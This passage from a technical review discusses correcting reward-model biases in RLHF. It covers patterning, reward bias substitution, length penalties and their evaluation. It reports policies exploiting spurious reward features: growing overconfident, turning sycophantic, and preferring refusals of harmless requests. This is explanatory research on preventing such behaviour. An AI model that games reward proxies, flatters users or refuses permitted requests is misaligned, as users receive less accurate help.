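where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair, and $L$ the average training loss. The covariance is taken over the altered models. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the Hard split, $\chi_{ij}$ is negative, and giving that pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss.

With three splits and 74,508 pairs, this gives a table of numbers, $\chi$, with three rows and 74,508 columns. To a first approximation, multiplying $\chi$ by a list of weight changes predicts how the three losses will move. Wang and colleagues want the reverse. They set a target $t = (2, -1, -2)$, which means a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ then gives the smallest set of weight changes that should produce this shift:

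$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^\dagger t)_j,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the pair's new weight and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For about 5% of pairs the weight comes out negative. Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs, so the method also relabels some data. Finally, they retrain the reward model from the start.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after, averaged over five training runs of a model built on Gemma 2 9B.

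| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

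Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, while the average of the three splits fell only from 66.9% to 66.4%. Part of the loss on Easy is due to weaker reliance on style. In the rough model, the effect of style fell by two thirds, from 1.13 to 0.38.

The overall figures average over large differences between subjects. Patterning almost removed the effect of style in chat but had no effect in code. On harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, it reversed the bias. The right response to these requests is a helpful answer, which is usually longer than a refusal, but the retrained model often preferred the refusal.

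Wang and colleagues traced much of this side effect to 2,112 training pairs, about 3% of the data, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the loss on the Easy version of these requests fell from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed at about 14 points. Few other methods let a developer trace a failure to particular examples.

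The weights aren't simply a penalty on length, since their correlation with the difference in word count is only −0.23. When Wang and colleagues based the weights on word count alone, at a similar overall strength, accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard, showing a strong bias in the other direction. They didn't tune this comparison, so a weaker version might have done better.

The weights also transfer to related models. Wang and colleagues reused them to train three other reward models. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Calculating the numbers in $\chi$ took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, so a developer could save money by doing it once on a small model and using the weights for larger ones in the same family.

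### Testing on the benchmark that set the target

Patterning uses RM-Bench both to set its target and to measure its success. The method never trains on the benchmark's answers, but it chooses weights for their effect on those particular questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. Results from Sun and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder method give a rough idea of how much smaller. On one Skywork reward model, their edit raised Hard accuracy by 13.2 points when they identified formatting features from RM-Bench examples, and by 9.2 points when they used independent examples.

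RewardBench 2 provides a partial check because its questions were not used to calculate the weights. Average accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, so patterning did little damage to the model's general judgement. But Wang and colleagues consulted this benchmark when they chose the target and the strength, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. RewardBench 2 also doesn't vary style separately from correctness, so it can't show whether the reduction in style bias carries over to new questions. Calculating the weights from half of RM-Bench's prompts and testing on the other half would show this better.

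A more detailed target may overfit to RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues also set 15 separate targets, one for each split of each subject. This almost eliminated the drop in Easy accuracy on harmless requests and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points, with a 10.2-point gain on Hard. But RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as before, and the method swapped the labels of 18% of the training pairs. A gentler version of the three-part target raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by only 0.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

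### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Curation (Skywork-Reward-V2) | Standards for judging many kinds of answer | Human checking, machine labelling and training on 26 million pairs |
| Same-meaning and same-length rewrites | The spurious feature, and a way to change it alone | About 19 new comparisons per original pair |
| Causal rubrics (Crome) | A language model that can list what makes an answer good | Rewriting and filtering answers |
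| RewardExplainer | Some human choices, and a judge of which behaviours are superficial | Repeated rewriting, and a few hours of training on one chip |
| Selected ties | The spurious feature, and edits that preserve quality | Scoring the candidates and retraining |
| Patterning | A benchmark that exposes the bias | About 2,000 chip-hours, plus retraining for each target |

For length or emojis, ties look like the easiest choice, because a program can often make the edits and training on ties doesn't push the bias past zero. For an unknown bias, RewardExplainer can at least suggest candidates. Curation takes the most human effort, but it did the most to improve the recognition of correct answers.

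Sycophancy is harder for most of these methods to handle. If a user is wrong, changing whether an answer agrees with the user also changes whether it is correct, so the two versions can't be labelled a tie. Crome could handle this by making the answer less accurate and labelling it as worse, if its language model knows the facts. Wang and colleagues suggest extending patterning by contrasting datasets that contain more and less sycophancy, but they haven't tried it yet.

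## Does removing one bias create another?

A correction removes one feature from the reward, but training still pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest on the remaining features. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias leads a policy to exploit another. A similar problem occurs in image recognition, where *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that making a classifier ignore one misleading cue could increase its reliance on another.

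A length penalty might cause substitution because language models sometimes hedge and elaborate when they are uncertain, which makes their answers longer. Many reward models already penalise hedging. With a length penalty added, a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" lowers the reward twice, once for the doubt and once for the extra words. The policy may drop such phrases, making its answers shorter, as the developer wanted, but also more confident than they should be.

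### Test answers and policy answers

A correction can work on the fixed test answers but fail on the answers a trained policy writes, even for the feature it targets. The earlier U-shaped bonus, which gives 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 points to answers of 100 to 500 words, is an example. If all the test answers have 100 to 300 words, the bonus falls by an average of 0.2 points per 100 words, and a straight-line correction adds 0.2 back. The correlation between length and the corrected bonus is then zero on the test answers. But between 300 and 500 words, the original bonus already rose by an average of 0.2 points per 100 words, so the correction increases a policy's gain from writing longer answers to 0.4.

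Other features can shift too, depending on how they vary with length in the policy's own answers. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters to users. In the reference policy's answers, the three features follow a normal distribution with means of 0 and variances of 1. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of their correlations and $w$ the list of weights in the reward. Multiplying this distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the optimal policy does, gives another normal distribution with the same $\Sigma$ and a mean of $\Sigma w/\beta$. Removing length from the reward lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the average of any other feature $j$ changes by

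$$-\frac{\Sigma_{j,\text{length}}}{\beta}.$$

If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises average confidence by $0.5/\beta$. The weight on confidence does not change, but the reward for length had been lowering confidence by favoring longer answers.

### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies with the same starting model and $\beta$, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. They look at the changes in true quality and in the averages of the spurious features that the correction didn't target.

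| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

These definitions are broader than the names suggest. A change in another spurious feature counts in either direction, so a length correction that improved a policy's answers and also made them less sycophantic would be "success with side effects". A case can also count as substitution without evidence that the change in the other feature caused the loss of quality.

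In other ways the definitions are too narrow. They use only averages, so they would miss a policy that became 20 points more confident on half its answers and 20 points less confident on the other half. They also exclude shifts towards features that are partly relevant to quality, such as length itself, even when a policy favours such a feature too much.

### What fixed test data can't show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed test data can reliably distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

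The proof uses the three-feature example and varies only the reference policy, keeping the test answers, the reward model, the correction and the definition of quality fixed. The table shows a version with $\beta = 1$, in which some correlations differ from those in the original proof.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
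|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Every test score is the same in all five rows, because nothing used to compute it has changed.

The theorem is less surprising than it first sounds, because test data that contain no information about the starting policy can't show how that policy will respond to a new reward. Test scores can still be useful predictors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policies under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

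A developer can also get around the theorem when the test answers come from the reference policy. If they know $\beta$, they can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces answers that the reference policy rarely produces, since the sample will contain few of them.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the spread of the reward scores, which matters even when the starting policy is fixed. A correction can widen that spread, which affects the policy like lowering $\beta$. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three standardized features, with weights of 0.5 on length and 1 each on confidence and quality. Length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality, and confidence and quality are independent of each other. Dropping the length term raises the variance of the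 scores from 1.25 to 2, because length had been partly cancelling the other two features. This increases the pressure on the policy as much as lowering $\beta$ by about a fifth.

A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the spurious features on answers from both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. The measurements are difficult to make because they require a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features, and preference data supply neither. A developer who lists three features can rule out substitution only among those three.

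### A length penalty in practice

To test whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against the Skywork-V2 Llama reward model that Fein and colleagues tested. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each setting on prompts from UltraFeedback.

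They then asked each policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers.

| | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
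| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the decline. Sycophancy, reported in the last row, showed no clear trend.

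Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution, with confidence as the new bias. This fits their definitions, but the policy's accuracy changed much more than its confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43 because accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4.

The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. If the policy had learned to win reward by sounding certain, the reward model should favour confident wording in its answers, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they count refusals. Alternatively, the penalty may have taught the policy to answer without first working through the question. That would fit the MMLU result, because MMLU questions need only a single-letter answer, which leaves little to shorten.

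The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes at $\lambda = 4$ could be due to chance. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It measured quality only with factual questions, so the shorter answers may have been better on the general instructions used in training.

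Shorter answers don't always come with lower TriviaQA accuracy. The policy that Li and colleagues trained with DIR also wrote shorter answers, but its TriviaQA score rose. So the change in accuracy depends on the correction and the starting model.

The closest independent evidence comes from *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which tested the same kind of penalty on three larger models with a different reward model. GPT-4's ratings of the penalised policies still declined late in training, this time because the policies refused too many requests. The paper gives examples of these refusals but doesn't compare the refusal rate with an unpenalised policy's.

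### Length and sycophancy

One bias is more likely to replace another when the two are linked inside the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found such a link between length and sycophancy, according to Lamparth and colleagues. Answers that exploited either bias occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also detected the other, and a policy optimised to exploit only one bias came to exploit both.

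A correction for length bias could also affect sycophancy, but not necessarily for the worse. If sycophantic answers are wordy, a length penalty should discourage sycophancy too.

In another setting, the link between length and sycophancy was reversed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour anyway were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post, possibly because taking someone's side needs less explanation than disagreeing with them. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy in this setting.

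The second link depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the same models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on who was at fault, siding with the author wasn't reliably related to the length of the written answer. The data are observational, so they show which features occur together but not what a penalty would do. In the length-penalty experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

### Re-testing two corrections

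Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two earlier corrections. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts a fitted curve of score against length, and Fein and colleagues' projection method removes a length direction from the activations. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without the corrections. The length-adjusted win rates below compare the corrected model's choices with the uncorrected model's.

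| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate: calibration | AlpacaEval win rate: projection | GSM8K accuracy: uncorrected | GSM8K accuracy: calibration | GSM8K accuracy: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
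| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

Calibration almost eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval, but only two of the five reward models then chose significantly better answers. Two chose significantly worse ones, and one showed no clear change. Most of these effects are small.

On GSM8K, calibration made the four newer models tend to score longer solutions to the same problem higher, raising the correlation between length and score from roughly zero to between 0.07 and 0.15. One likely reason is that harder problems need longer solutions and receive lower scores, so subtracting the pooled curve raises the scores of longer solutions.

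A developer could have found this new preference by comparing answers to the same prompt, without training a policy. That check wouldn't have predicted which models would choose worse answers, though. On AlpacaEval, the small Skywork Qwen model ended up with the strongest preference for short answers (a correlation of −0.23), but its choices still improved.

The re-tests show that a correction can succeed on a pooled measure but fail in use. They don't show that one bias replaced another, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or other features of the chosen answers. The comparison may also favour projection, because Lamparth and Fein helped to design that method and the re-tests used a single calibration strength rather than tuning it for each reward model.

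### The survey, DIR and InfoRM

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success as they define it.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five works, though for calibration and projection the evidence comes from the re-tests above. In another of the five, Singhal and colleagues balanced datasets by length. The policy from the balanced RLCD data won 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, while the one from the balanced Stack data won 57%. Twelve more works, including ODIN, Crome, and Kim and colleagues' rewritten answers, reported better policies but didn't measure a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen, including PRISM and patterning, didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

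These counts don't mean that the corrections failed, because most of the works predate the criteria and a method can succeed even if nobody measured its side effects.

DIR is one of the thirteen undetermined works. According to the survey, its experiments mix bias removal with general improvements on downstream tasks. Li and colleagues did train policies, which had higher average scores and gave shorter answers. But their uncorrected baseline was a public Skywork reward model rather than their own reward model trained without the penalty, so other differences between the two models could explain part of the gain. They also didn't report whether the policies became more confident, more sycophantic or more heavily formatted.

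In their experiment with two penalties, which tested only reward models, each penalty made the other less effective on its target. This is a partial warning. By the survey's criteria, the evidence for DIR is consistent with success, with or without side effects, but also with harmful substitution.

The survey doesn't include InfoRM, and its definitions fit InfoRM less well because the method doesn't target a named feature. Applying them would require a list of every spurious feature. Miao and colleagues' evidence is stronger than DIR's in that they tested four language models and tracked unusual answers from the policy itself during training. But a low share of unusual answers doesn't show whether typical answers became more confident or more sycophantic.

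The InfoRM harmlessness tests also make it hard to isolate the effect of compression, because the comparison policy had a KL penalty and the policy trained with InfoRM alone didn't. InfoRM therefore doesn't meet the survey's standard for success either.

### A checklist and its cost

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for anyone who proposes a correction. The main ones are:

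1. Optimise a policy for the original reward and another for the corrected one, using best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning.
2. Measure the change in quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
3. Measure other features of both policies' answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and state which features were on the list.
4. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.
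5. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, and compare answers to the same prompt as well as pooled answers.
6. Estimate the correction on at least two kinds of data, such as human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs.
7. If quality doesn't improve, try the correction at partial strength. An improvement there means that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed something useful.

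Testing more features catches more side effects but also produces more false alarms. If a developer tests ten independent features at the 5% significance level and none has changed, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues don't adjust for multiple tests, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss one bias replacing another.

The full checklist multiplies the number of training runs. Two rewards, two starting models and four repetitions require 16 runs, compared with 12 in the length-penalty experiment. Testing the correction at three partial strengths raises the total to 40, and estimating the correction on a second dataset raises it to 72. Each run can be small, as when Lamparth and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter policy for 600 steps on a single graphics processor.

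Best-of-N sampling takes much less compute than training a policy. The AlpacaEval re-test used 32,768 answers, 64 for each of 512 prompts. A developer can generate these once and score them again for every version of the correction. But best-of-N can select only from answers the starting model already writes, so it may miss biases that a policy would exploit after longer training.
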